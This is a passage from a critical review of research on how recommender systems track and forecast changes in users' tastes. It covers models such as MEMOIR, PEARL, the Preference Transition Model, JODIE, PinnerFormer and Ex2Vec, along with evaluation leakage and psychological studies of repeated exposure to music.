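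DRIFT can also recognise a boundary only in hindsight, because one of its measurements uses the actions that follow. A listener might play their first jazz album because their taste is changing or because they need music for one dinner party, and DRIFT cannot distinguish the two without the listener's later choices.

*MEMOIR* adds an explicit prediction of each customer's future taste. It groups the customer's Amazon reviews by month and uses a small language model to turn each month's reviews into an embedding. It then combines an average of these embeddings weighted towards recent months, the difference between the last two, and a prediction of the next one. Two customers who now buy the same running shoes can therefore get different recommendations if one has been running for years and the other has just begun.

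MEMOIR and its strongest rival, UniSRec, scored almost the same (0.0643 against 0.0641) on a measure that rewards placing the right item near the top of the list. When the study divided customers by its drift score, which noise can inflate, MEMOIR led among the quarter with the highest drift (0.0653 against 0.0612) and the quarter with the lowest (0.0714 against 0.0703), while UniSRec led in the middle half (0.0610 against 0.0578). UniSRec led in all three groups on the simpler measure of whether the right item appeared in the top ten.

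MEMOIR was ahead among the customers who change least and behind in the middle group, though its lead should be smallest in the first group if it came from modelling change. Removing the parts that deal with change also made little difference. The score was 0.0644 without the training term that encourages steady movement in one direction, and 0.0633 without the division into months. Replacing the items' text-based embeddings with random starting values raised it to 0.0650. The study suggests, but hasn't tested, that the assumption of steady movement may suit customers at both extremes better than those in the middle, whose tastes may swing back and forth.

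### Forgetting only what has gone out of date

When a person's preference changes, only some of what a system has learned about them becomes wrong. A person who used to want short answers from a chatbot and now wants long ones still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for choosing among chatbot answers that is designed to forget selectively. The method tracks its certainty about different features of answers and occasionally tries answers it is less certain about. When its prediction error is larger than the recent average for that user, it lowers its certainty about only the features of the answer it misjudged.

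The test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers reversed the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite answers became the worst. The scores below are average ratings of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the end of the test:

| Users with reversed ratings | Random choice | Model that never updates | Model that updates and picks its best guess | PEARL |
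|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

A model that never updates did worse than random choice once three-quarters of the users had changed. PEARL did best in every case where users changed. When nobody changed, it fell slightly short, but the difference was not statistically significant.

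These results may overstate how quickly PEARL would adapt to real people. Users had only about 3.3 interactions each, and the test went through them ten times. After the first pass, PEARL led the model that picks its best guess by only 0.004 when half the users had their ratings reversed, and it was behind when a quarter did. Reversing all of a user's ratings is also an odd way to model a partial change, since someone who liked accurate, well-written answers now prefers inaccurate, clumsy ones. In a gentler test, the ratings of 75 per cent of users changed over the first three passes and then stayed the same. PEARL finished at 0.641 and the best-guess model at 0.605, but a version of PEARL without selective forgetting reached 0.639. Nearly all of the lead therefore came from trying uncertain answers, and trying more of them for users it had recently misjudged.

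### Tests that leak the future

Many of the tests behind such results give a model data from after the moment it is supposed to predict. The most obvious case is a random split, which assigns a user's actions to training and testing regardless of date. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that the training data may then include later actions than the test data. If a listener takes up jazz in March, a random split may train the model on her jazz plays from April and then test it on those from March, so the model only has to fill a gap in a change already in its training data.

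The more common leave-one-out test hides each user's last action, which preserves the order of that user's history but still leaks the future through other users. If one person's record ends in 2019 and another's in 2023, the model trains on both before predicting the 2019 action. If pop fans began moving to jazz in 2021, the training data would include that shift, which no service could have known about in 2019. *SplitLight* (2026), a tool for checking datasets, found that leave-one-out made the training and test periods overlap almost completely and that most test items had later data in the training set. Goel and colleagues note that dividing each user's history in a fixed ratio, such as 8:1:1, causes the same problem.

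In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers on sequence models from three major conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 77.3 per cent used leave-one-out tests, 16 per cent split the data at a single date for all users, and 6.7 per cent combined such a date with next-item prediction. DRIFT's results also come from leave-one-out tests. The leak may make the scores higher than they would be in a live service, but it doesn't necessarily favour DRIFT over its rivals, which had the same advantage.

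A single cut-off date stops the leak, but researchers must still decide where to put it and what data the model receives during the test. On one set of film ratings, the usual practice of reserving the last tenth of the data produced a test period of more than two years, because most of the ratings came early. Gusak and colleagues favour revealing each user's actions one by one, as the HORIZON benchmark does, since a live service works that way. This is a good test of tracking. To test forecasting, researchers would make all the predictions from the history before the cut-off and compare them with everything the user did afterwards, an older practice that Gusak and colleagues also describe.

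Averaging a recommender's accuracy over time can also hide its failure to keep up with a change of taste. A recommender that is useless for a month after each change, and perfect otherwise, scores about 96 per cent on a user whose taste changes once every two years. In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2021), Scheidt and Beel looked at the papers from the previous year's RecSys, the field's main conference. Of the 55 that evaluated algorithms, 89 per cent gave each result as a single number, without showing how it varied over time. Scheidt and Beel then ran six algorithms on ten datasets, retraining them as the data grew. Accuracy changed over time on 90 per cent of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed on 60 per cent. Much of this probably reflects the amount of data, since the rankings mostly settled down as the datasets grew.

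Researchers can measure that month directly only if they know when the change happened, which they can rarely tell from natural data. The main advantage of artificial changes such as PEARL's is that researchers know the date and size of each one, so they can count how many interactions a method needs to recover.

Artificial changes of this kind can't be used to test forecasting, because the researchers impose them and a user's earlier ratings contain no sign of the coming reversal. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe PEARL's trigger as reactive and suggest looking for a way to detect drift before errors build up. Early detection might be possible with real changes, if people who are about to take up jazz, for example, behave differently beforehand.

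A simple way to test whether a tracker can forecast is to stop updating it on 1 January 2024 and compare its predictions with what users play in January 2026, especially users whose tastes changed in between. The equations of dynamic Poisson factorisation imply that its ranking for 2026 will be the same as its ranking for 2024, so it is a persistence baseline with a careful estimate of present tastes. This baseline is harder to beat than copying last month's genres, because the tracker has already averaged out unusual months. A forecast that beats a well-tuned, frozen tracker has probably captured something about how tastes are changing.

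## Can a model say where a taste will go next?

To forecast a change in a listener's taste before it begins, a model needs evidence of which way the taste is likely to move. The Preference Transition Model, which Sanna Passino and colleagues developed at Spotify, gets this evidence from other people's listening histories. It uses the rates at which listeners have moved between genres to predict what each person will listen to in the next period.

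### How the Preference Transition Model works

The model divides time into periods, such as quarters, and records what share of a user's plays went to each genre in each period. It then keeps a running average of those shares:

average(t) = (1 − γ) × average(t − 1) + γ × shares(t)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all users. On the Spotify data it came out at 0.36, so the latest quarter has a weight of 36 per cent and everything before it has a weight of 64 per cent.

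The next step multiplies this average by a table of transition rates, A, with a row and a column for every genre. Each row shows where listening to one genre tends to go in the next period, and its entries add up to 1:

forecast(t + 1) = average(t) × A

Suppose there are only three genres, with these rates:

| From | To pop | To soul | To jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Soul | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
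| Jazz | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

A new listener played only pop in her first quarter, then 60 per cent pop and 40 per cent soul in her second. With γ at 0.5, her average is 0.8 pop, 0.2 soul and 0 jazz. The forecast for her third quarter is:

- Pop: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.730
- Soul: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.214
- Jazz: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056

She has never played jazz, but the model predicts that it will make up 5.6 per cent of her listening. The persistence baseline would predict none. That baseline is the same model with γ set to 1 and a table in which every genre keeps all of its listening.

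If she had played only pop in both quarters, the forecast for jazz would be 2 per cent, as it would for every other listener with an all-pop history. The figure is an average over those listeners, so it would be the same if all of them moved a fiftieth of their plays to jazz or if one in fifty switched completely.

Estimating γ and the table together would take too much computation, so Sanna Passino and colleagues estimate γ first. For each user, they find the γ at which her average best predicts her listening in the next period without any transitions, then take the mean across users. An algorithm then adjusts the transition rates to make the listening that followed as probable as possible. The model handles the total number of plays separately, so listening twice as much in the summer doesn't count as a change in taste.

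### Results on four datasets

Sanna Passino and colleagues trained the model on all periods except the last and then predicted the last one. The table gives the average total variation distance between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better:

| Data | Users | Categories | Period | Transition model | Repeat last period | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 10,000 | 4,430 genres | Quarter | 0.378 | 0.389 | 0.416 |
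| Last.fm | 450 | 1,500 tags | Quarter | 0.277 | 0.301 | 0.294 |
| MovieLens | 1,320 | 1,128 tags | Year | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.637 |
| Yelp | 1,808 | 192 cuisines | Year | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.542 |

The transition model beat the persistence baseline on all four datasets, but on Spotify the difference was only 0.011. For someone who plays 2,700 tracks a quarter, that means assigning about 30 more tracks to the right genre.

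The averaging step could account for much or all of this gain. For the hypothetical listener who always likes ten genres equally and plays 100 tracks a quarter, repeating the last quarter's shares gives an expected distance of 0.17. A long-running average with γ at 0.36 reduces it to about 0.13 by cancelling some of the noise. Sanna Passino and colleagues did not test the average without the transition table, so nobody can tell from their results how much the table adds.

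One rival model had transition rates but no averaging, and it did worse than the persistence baseline on all four datasets. It also predicted the number of plays in each genre instead of each genre's share of plays. Sanna Passino and colleagues attribute its poor results to that difference, but the lack of averaging could be just as important.

In the second test, models predicted whether each genre's share would rise or fall. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen genre that rose than to a randomly chosen one that fell. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On Spotify, the transition model scored 0.698, compared with 0.581 for a baseline that predicted each genre would continue in its most recent direction.

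Averaging helps in predicting the direction of change too. Suppose jazz is a steady 10 per cent of someone's taste but happened to be 14 per cent of her plays last quarter. Her average will be closer to 10, so the model will predict a fall, and it will usually be right. A model can therefore predict many rises and falls correctly even when people's tastes stay the same and only random variation changes what they play.

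Forecasting which never-played genres a user will try is closer to forecasting a new taste. The persistence baseline can't do this because it predicts zero for all of them. On Spotify, the transition model had a high ROC-AUC of 0.889 but a PR-AUC of only 0.039.

The two scores are compatible because new genres are rare. Suppose a listener has never played 4,000 of the genres and will try 20 of them next quarter. A ROC-AUC of 0.889 means that each of those 20 ranks above 88.9 per cent of the other 3,980, on average, so about 440 genres she won't play rank above a typical one that she will. Those 440 lower the PR-AUC, which averages the model's precision (the fraction of its picks that are correct) over shorter and longer lists of picks. A score of 0.039 means that about 4 per cent of the picks are correct on average. Random picks would score 0.005 in this example, so the model would be about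 eight times better than chance.

Much of that skill doesn't depend on the order of events. A form of matrix factorisation that used only each user's average listening over the whole period scored 0.853 and 0.025 on the same two measures. This method captures which genres tend to have the same listeners, but not which genres those listeners take up first. The transition model's advantage over it, 0.036 on the first measure and 0.014 on the second, is a better guide to what the timing of people's listening adds.

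### Where simpler models did better

On Yelp, the same matrix factorisation model best predicted users' overall shares. On Last.fm, dynamic Poisson factorisation, the random-walk model, was better at predicting never-played genres, with a ROC-AUC of 0.676 against 0.655. For genres missing only from the latest quarter, the number of plays in the quarter before that was a better predictor than the transition model, with a PR-AUC of 0.433 against 0.421.

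Sanna Passino and colleagues suggest that small datasets favour models with fewer parameters. This is plausible for Last.fm, where the model had to estimate 2.25 million transition rates from 450 users. It is less convincing for Yelp, where the winning model has about 100,000 parameters, more than the roughly 37,000 rates in the transition table. The winning model may have done well because it gives all years equal weight, which helps if a typical user reviews only a few restaurants a year.

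The random-walk model did very badly on Spotify, with a distance of 0.909, but this is weak evidence against random walks because the test gave the model only five interests per user, while Charlin and colleagues had used 20. The persistence baseline, which also assumes no direction of change, had a distance of 0.389.

MovieLens may be a poor dataset for studying how tastes change. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) found that users' preferences among broad groups of films stay fairly fixed, even as they rate a wider range of films. The large yearly distances on MovieLens, about 0.6, may come mostly from dividing a modest number of ratings among 1,128 narrow tags.

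### Which way listeners move

The transition rate from one genre to another can differ from the rate in reverse. The largest difference in the Spotify table is between jam band, a genre known for long improvisations, and jamgrass, which mixes that style with bluegrass. The estimated rate is 0.87 from jamgrass to jam band and 0.0014 in reverse. From Galician indie to Galician rock, the rate is 0.70, compared with 0.003 in reverse.

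At least one of the published figures is wrong. The same list gives a rate of 0.44 from jamgrass to "focus" music. Adding the 0.87 for jam bands makes 1.31, but the rates from one genre can't add up to more than 1.

Even correct rates would not show that tastes develop from jamgrass to jam band, because the difference between the rates could come from the sizes of the genres. If 1,000 people listen to jam bands and ten listen to jamgrass, and nine people move each way, the rate is 0.9 from jamgrass to jam band and 0.009 in the other direction. The first rate is a hundred times the second, although equal numbers of people moved. Sanna Passino and colleagues also found that people were more likely to leave unpopular genres than popular ones, which fits this explanation.

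Many of the most lopsided pairs are a genre and one of its subgenres, such as chanson and vintage chanson. Someone who has always liked old French songs could play more tracks labeled chanson one quarter and more labeled vintage chanson the next. A better test of direction would count how many people who now play both genres started with each.

Sanna Passino and colleagues also use the table to find routes between distant genres. They look for a chain of genres whose weakest link is as strong as possible, with a small penalty for long chains. The routes from classical music to more modern styles pass through the late Romantic era, and tropical house links electronic dance music to much of the rest of the map. Each link comes from people's listening in consecutive quarters, but different links may come from different people, so the existence of a route doesn't mean that anyone has followed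 all of it.

### Looking further ahead

The published tests predict only one period ahead. To forecast two years ahead with quarterly data, you could feed each forecast back into the model as if it had come true. With the three-genre table, the listener's predicted jazz share rises from 5.6 per cent next quarter to 21 per cent in the eighth.

But if you keep multiplying by the table, the forecast for every listener, even one who has only ever played jazz, approaches the same mixture of 23 per cent pop, 24 per cent soul and 53 per cent jazz. This happens because all users share one table. If listeners can get from any genre to any other, repeated multiplication eventually removes the effect of where they started. Such a forecast would be right only if people's tastes became much more alike. Sanna Passino and colleagues propose separate tables for different groups of listeners, which would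 help, though the forecasts within each group would still converge.

The MovieLens and Yelp tests have the longest horizons because their periods are whole years. The model beat the persistence baseline by 0.017 on MovieLens and 0.035 on Yelp. All four tests excluded users who were inactive in any period.

Each dataset also had only one test period. For Spotify's British users it was April to June 2020, during the country's first Covid lockdown, when many people who normally listened while commuting were at home. The lockdown could have made either the persistence baseline or the transition rates learned in normal times less accurate than usual. Repeating the test on several earlier quarters would show whether the 0.011 advantage is typical.

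### Changes that come with experience

The transition model links changes in taste to calendar time. McAuley and Leskovec link them instead to a person's experience, so two people who started reviewing beer in 2003 and 2010 can have similar tastes if they are at the same stage.

Their model has five levels of experience, each with its own recommender that has separate embeddings and biases. A user can stay at a level or move up, but never down. Users progress at different speeds, and some never reach the top. The fitting algorithm alternates between adjusting each recommender to suit the ratings at its level and assigning each user's ratings to the levels that best explain them, without moving any user down.

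On 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films, this approach reduced the squared error on users' latest ratings by an average of 14 per cent compared with a standard recommender. It was 10 per cent better than the next-best model, in which the whole community changed together.

The improvement depended on learning how quickly each person moved through the levels. On Amazon film reviews, the standard recommender had an error of 1.379. Dividing every user's history into equal stretches of time lowered the error only to 1.376, while fitting the levels to each person's ratings lowered it to 1.051.

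The test did not measure whether the model could predict a user's progress, though. The model gave each test rating the experience level of the same user's nearest training rating in time, so it treated her latest ratings as if she were still at her last known level. To forecast that a fan of action films will come to enjoy *Seven Samurai*, it would also have to predict when she will reach a higher level. The five recommenders could then show how her ratings are likely to change. McAuley and Leskovec did find that users who later left a site had gained experience more slowly from their first few reviews onward.

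Their results also suggest limits on how far such changes go. The products that experts liked more than beginners did nearly always had high ratings overall, and those that experts liked less nearly always had low ratings. The study found no products that beginners disliked and experts liked. Experience mostly strengthened people's existing opinions, which is a smaller change than a pop fan turning to jazz.

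### Moving a taste forward while the user is away

JODIE, a model from *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec, 2019), explicitly predicts a user's future embedding. After each action, a recurrent neural network updates the embeddings of the user and the item. Until the user's next action, the model changes her embedding according to how much time, Δ, has passed:

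predicted embedding(t + Δ) = (1 + w) × embedding(t), where w = W × Δ

The model multiplies entry by entry and learns the rates W during training. Suppose a listener's embedding is 0.9 for pop and 0.1 for jazz, and the daily rates are −0.002 and 0.01. After 30 days away, her embedding will be 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846 for pop and 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 for jazz.

The rates are the same for all users, so identical embeddings always change in the same way. An entry of zero stays at zero however long the user is away. Because the next action triggers an update, the model rarely has to project a daily listener's taste more than a few hours ahead. It learns the rates from the gaps between actions, by predicting the next item. In this example, the model would predict that after a year's absence she prefers jazz (0.465) to pop (0.243), but the short gaps between a typical user's plays give it little evidence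 about absences that long.

Kumar and colleagues tested JODIE on posts to Reddit forums, edits to Wikipedia pages and plays on Last.fm. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right item comes first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. JODIE scored 0.726 on Reddit, 0.746 on Wikipedia and 0.195 on Last.fm, each at least 20 per cent higher than the score of any of the six rival models.

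However, the comparison did not include a rule that always predicts the user's previous item. Users repeated their previous item in 79 per cent of actions in one of the Reddit and Wikipedia datasets and 61 per cent in the other, though the paper's text and appendix disagree about which is which. If the test data were as repetitive, that rule would score at least 0.79 on one of the two datasets, higher than JODIE scored on either.

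### Training on the coming weeks

*PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that the image-sharing site Pinterest has used since 2021. The model is a transformer that learns from what users do over the next 28 days, rather than learning to predict their next action. In training, it has to predict, from various points in a user's history, an image that she will save or look at closely for more than ten seconds within that period.

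The main test was a forecast. The model produced one embedding per user, and Pancha and colleagues left it unchanged for two weeks. They then measured what share of the images the user engaged with in that time would have ranked in the top ten against a million random images. The share was 22.9 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent for a similar model trained to predict only the next action.

This improvement doesn't show that the model can forecast changes in taste. If a user has liked gardening for years and spends one evening looking at wedding dresses for a friend, a model trained to predict her next action should favour dresses. A model trained to predict her actions over the next four weeks should favour gardening, and it will probably do better over the two weeks because her taste hasn't changed. Pancha and colleagues say their training method helps the model learn stable interests.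 They didn't compare the model with a simple rule that repeats each user's usual topics.

Training on a longer period also made the recommendations slightly less varied across users. Pancha and colleagues think this is because predicting further ahead is harder, so the model recommends images that are popular with everyone. When they trained the model on 28 days instead of 14, its score on the two-week test rose slightly, from 22.3 to 22.9 per cent, but they attribute this to more training examples per user.

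Fresh data helped more than training the model to predict over a longer period. When the next-action model updated its embedding after every action, it found 25.1 per cent of the images, more than PinnerFormer with its two-week-old embedding. PinnerFormer with constant updates did best, at 26.4 per cent. Constant updates make the test easier, since each prediction comes just before the action, but the results show how much of the accuracy over two weeks depends on tracking users' recent actions.

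### Later models and simple baselines

Marey and colleagues tried to reproduce the Preference Transition Model for their 2025 study of genres on Deezer. Their version performed unexpectedly poorly, and they had no published code to check it against, so they left its scores out. They did compare their own model with the persistence baseline.

The model starts from the persistence forecast and corrects it. For each genre a user played, it records which other genres she played just before or after that one in each month, and looks for patterns that recur across many users. A classifier uses these patterns to predict which genres will disappear from the user's listening and which of her old genres will return. The model sets the share of a disappearing genre to zero and gives a returning genre its average share over the user's whole history.

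On Deezer, the corrections reduced the distance from 0.366 to 0.348 for predictions one month ahead. On a sample of 200 Last.fm users with three-month periods, they increased it from 0.491 to 0.506. The model's ROC-AUC for predicting new genres on Last.fm was an almost perfect 0.999, so the extra error probably came from giving returning genres the wrong share or removing genres that users kept listening to.

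The patterns themselves may be useful for forecasting. For the same number of plays, a genre was more likely to last if the user played several of its tracks in a row than if she scattered them among other genres. People who played hard rock alongside both rock and metal tended to keep listening to it, while those whose listening showed little connection between rock and metal tended to drop it.

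Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, set a shorter-range task: predicting how often each Last.fm user will play each genre over the next week. The measure is NDCG@10, which is highest when a model correctly orders the user's ten most-played genres. In *DyNA-Mixer* (Zheng, Wang and Lin, 2026), published in November, the results on this task were:

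| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| JODIE | 0.350 |
| Repeat the latest shares | 0.357 |
| Average of all past listening | 0.472 |
| Moving average of recent listening | 0.497 |
| NAVIS, the best earlier model | 0.520 |
| DyNA-Mixer | 0.544 |

JODIE did no better than repeating the latest shares, and both did much worse than a moving average. *Enhancing the Expressivity of Temporal Graph Networks through Source-Target Identification* (2024) offers a reason some complex models do badly here. It proves that temporal graph networks, a popular design for such data, cannot calculate a moving average, however much data they have. They can't repeat the latest shares either, since that is a moving average over a single period.

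The newest model's lead over a simple average may be smaller than it looks in the table. *An Empirical Evaluation of Temporal Graph Benchmark* (2023) reports 0.518 for a moving average on the same task. This average is probably the fairer comparison, because it appears to use the same past shares that DyNA-Mixer receives.

Most of DyNA-Mixer's accuracy comes from each user's own past listening to each genre. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part that learns from other users, the score fell only from 0.544 to 0.542. So using one person's changes in taste to help predict another's, as the Preference Transition Model does, added almost nothing over a week.

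DyNA-Mixer also cannot predict that someone will take up a new genre. To save computation, it gives the lowest possible score to any genre missing from the user's last 150 records. This limitation hardly affects its benchmark results, because only 0.5 per cent of the listening in the test period is to genres absent from the listener's training data.

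## Can repeated exposure predict when liking will rise and fall?

Playing a song can change how much a listener likes it, but the forecasting methods described so far treat a play mainly as evidence of what she likes. If her liking changes in a regular pattern as she repeats a song, a music service could count her plays and predict the change before it shows in her behaviour.

Psychologists have long proposed that liking for something new follows an inverted U, rising over the first exposures, peaking, and then falling as the exposures continue. The rise is the mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968, in which repeated contact with a thing is enough to make people like it more. The later fall is called satiation.

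A forecast from this curve can contradict every method that extends the recent past. Suppose a listener has enjoyed a song a little more on each of her first ten plays. The persistence baseline predicts that she will like it just as much next week, and a trend line predicts that she will like it more. A curve that peaks at ten plays predicts that she will like it less.

### Familiarity and tedium

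In 1970 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the inverted U as two processes working against each other. Something new can be confusing or faintly threatening, and harmless contact with it makes it more pleasant. Each exposure also adds some boredom. A made-up formula shows how the two combine after n plays of a song:

change in liking = 4 × (1 − e^(−n/5)) − 0.1 × n

The first term is familiarity, which grows quickly and levels off at 4. The second is tedium, which keeps growing. Predicted liking, familiarity minus tedium, is 2.5 after ten plays, close to its peak, then 1.0 after 30 and zero after 40. For someone who already knows the song well, familiarity has leveled off, so more plays only add tedium and liking falls.

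Experiments have found a rise in liking much more consistently than a fall. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, played 50 students short piano sequences, some of them 64 times. Students who listened closely, counting the notes, liked the repeated sequences about as much as new ones. Students who heard them in one ear while following a story in the other came to like them more. With recordings of real music, liking rose and then fell among close listeners, but only rose among background listeners. A streaming log doesn't record how closely anyone was listening, so the same 30 plays could precede either a fall in liking or a further rise.

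Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found that average liking kept rising over 28 hearings, for both simple and complex music. Fifteen adults heard 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts about once a day for four weeks and rated them at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings. Four people's liking declined slightly by the 19th or 28th hearing, but none of these declines was statistically significant. Madison and Schiölde argue that earlier studies found satiation because they used artificial sounds or repeated one excerpt many times in a session. But their participants had agreed to listen for 40 minutes a day, so they may have been unusually tolerant of repetition.

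Reviews of the literature don't settle whether liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) cites a review in which 50 of 57 studies of music were compatible with an inverted U or a segment of one. That test is easy to pass, because a steady rise and a steady fall both count as segments. The paper also cites an analysis of 268 curves for many kinds of stimuli, which found an inverted U overall, but the fitted curve for sounds showed liking falling and then rising.

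### New albums and classic rock

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin work at Deezer, whose logs contain far more repetition than a laboratory could arrange. For two months, they followed listeners of seven albums released on 19 November 2021, which had 124 tracks in total. They kept only the 125,000 users who had come across at least one track 40 times. They measured interest by the share of users who played a track for at least 30 seconds instead of skipping it.

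Interest in the new albums rose over the first exposures and then declined. A fitted quadratic curve peaked at 12 exposures. Interest in 30 classic rock albums, such as Nirvana's *Nevermind*, only declined. Berlyne's account explains the difference if most people who play *Nevermind* already know it. But the two sets of albums also differed in genre and probably in audience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. A more convincing test would compare people hearing an old album for the first time with people returning to it.

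The rise is also very small. According to the published coefficients, the fitted chance of playing a new track was 78.9 per cent at the second exposure, 79.5 per cent at the twelfth and 74.8 per cent at the fortieth. The quadratic fits the data only roughly, so the true rise may be steeper. Still, a service that relied on the fitted curve would predict a play at all 40 exposures.

All the users in this analysis reached 40 exposures, so people dropping out can't have created the curve. But this rule leaves out everyone who tired of a track after five plays, so the peak at 12 applies only to fans. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, included less devoted listeners in a second dataset and grouped them by how often they eventually encountered a track. Interest rose and then fell in the groups with at least 17 exposures, but only fell in the group with 5 to 16. At the first exposure,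 about 62 per cent of users in every group played most of the track. A service can sort listeners into these groups only afterwards, so it can't tell from the group curves which course a new listener's interest will take.

The number of exposures at which interest peaks also varies, as it did among four songs from one Adele album. Users aged 21 or under began with less interest in the new albums than older users did, but their interest rose more and then fell faster.

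An average curve may not describe any individual. Suppose half of a group skip a song the first five times it comes up and always play it after that, while the other half play it the first fifteen times and always skip it after that. The share playing it goes from 50 per cent to 100 and back to 50, although nobody's interest has both risen and fallen. To forecast one person's liking, a model has to estimate where she is on her own curve.

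### A distance that shrinks with each play

Ex2Vec, another embedding model, is designed to predict from repeated exposure when liking will rise and fall. In most such models, the best recommendations are the songs closest to the user. In Ex2Vec, the most appealing songs are at a middle distance, because the user knows very close songs too well and finds very distant ones too strange.

Each play brings the song closer to the user, and the effect wears off with time:

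distance now = base distance − λ × Σ (time since each play + c)^(−0.5)

The sum runs over all the times she has played the song, and the distance can't fall below zero. The step size λ differs between users. The constant c stops a play that has only just happened from having an unlimited effect. The exponent comes from a standard model of human memory, in which each use of a memory strengthens it and the gain then fades. Interest is a quadratic function of the distance:

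interest = α × distance + β × distance² + constants

When β is negative, this curve has a peak. A final step converts interest into the probability that the user will play the song when it next comes up.

Suppose a new song starts at a distance of 6, time is measured in days, λ and c are both 1, and interest is 8 × distance − distance² − 14, which peaks at a distance of 4.

| Situation | Distance | Interest | Chance of a play |
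|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first play | 6 | −2 | 12% |
| Just after two plays | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Just after five plays in a row | 1 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 15 days after those five plays | 4.75 | 1.4 | 81% |
| 99 days after them | 5.5 | −0.25 | 44% |

The same formula applies to classic rock. A familiar song might start at a distance of 3, already closer than the distance at which liking peaks, so each play makes it less appealing.

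If the user in the table never plays the song again, the distance gradually returns towards 6 and her interest towards 12 per cent, their values before she first heard it. Ex2Vec can therefore represent temporary changes in interest from repeated listening, but not a lasting change in taste.

### What 64 per cent is worth

To test the model, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin used 1.5 million exposures involving 3,600 users and 878 songs. For each user, they removed all exposures to four songs from the training data, using two of the songs to tune the model and two to test it. The model then predicted whether the user would play more than 80 per cent of the song at each exposure.

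The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on plays and its accuracy on skips, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Ex2Vec scored 64.3 per cent. Predicting that the user would do the same as last time scored 59.9 per cent. The three other methods, two of which used only the timing and frequency of past plays, scored lower, between 57.5 and 58.2 per cent.

On 1,000 plays and 1,000 skips, Ex2Vec would make about 1,285 correct predictions and the one-line rule about 1,198, so both would be wrong more than 700 times. The 87 additional correct predictions are useful to a service choosing whether to keep a song in tonight's playlist, because it makes millions of these choices a day and a wrong one only leads the listener to skip a song.

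Ex2Vec's margin over the one-line rule is weaker evidence for the inverted U, because Ex2Vec also estimates how readily each user plays songs in general and how readily people play each song, and the rule uses neither. A version of Ex2Vec with a straight line in place of the quadratic would have shown how much the curve adds, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

The test also looked only one exposure ahead. For each prediction, the model used the times of the user's earlier plays of that song, and it did not have to predict whether she would encounter the song again. Because the researchers picked the test songs at random rather than by date, the model could learn from other people's plays that came after the ones it was predicting. A test of the curve as a forecast would stop the updates after, say, the fifth exposure and have the model predict when interest will change direction.

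### Deezer's follow-up in 2025

In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 11 million interactions from 40,600 users. Interest again followed an inverted U, this time peaking at around ten plays. Users were also especially likely to replay a song straight after it finished and about 24 hours later. A model that only counts plays would miss this daily habit, which has little to do with familiarity or boredom.

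Sguerra and colleagues then used these patterns to try to improve recommendations. Many recommenders treat a higher play count as stronger evidence that someone likes a song. The researchers instead gave more weight to plays that occurred at counts and intervals where people rarely skip. They trained the same matrix factorisation model with each weighting and tested whether it could find two songs that each user later played for the first time.

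On Deezer, the share of these songs in the top ten recommendations rose from 2.39 to 2.47 per cent, or about 34 more songs out of 41,600 (two for each of about 20,800 users). On Last.fm, the share rose from 3.43 to 3.51 per cent, but with a different version of the weights. The improvements were statistically significant, though the test measured only whether they would hold if the model were retrained from new random starting values. This is the closest the Deezer studies come to predicting new tastes, and using the curve improved the results very little.

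### Three rules, three futures

Repetition can affect people in other ways. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into rules for updating a user's embedding. The examples below use the pop listener from earlier, whose embedding is 0.9 for pop and 0.1 for jazz. The service plays her a jazz album with the embedding (0.1, 0.9), which scores 0.18 for her. The strength of each effect, γ, is 0.1.

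The first rule is for mere exposure. The user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever she has just encountered:

new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

Her pop entry falls by 0.1 × 0.8 to 0.82, and her jazz entry rises by the same amount to 0.18.

The second is for operant conditioning, in which people and animals do more of what has rewarded them and less of what has disappointed them. The rule compares the user's rating of the item with what she expected, a running average of her past ratings:

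surprise = arctan(rating − expected rating)

new taste = old taste + γ × |surprise| × (± item − old taste)

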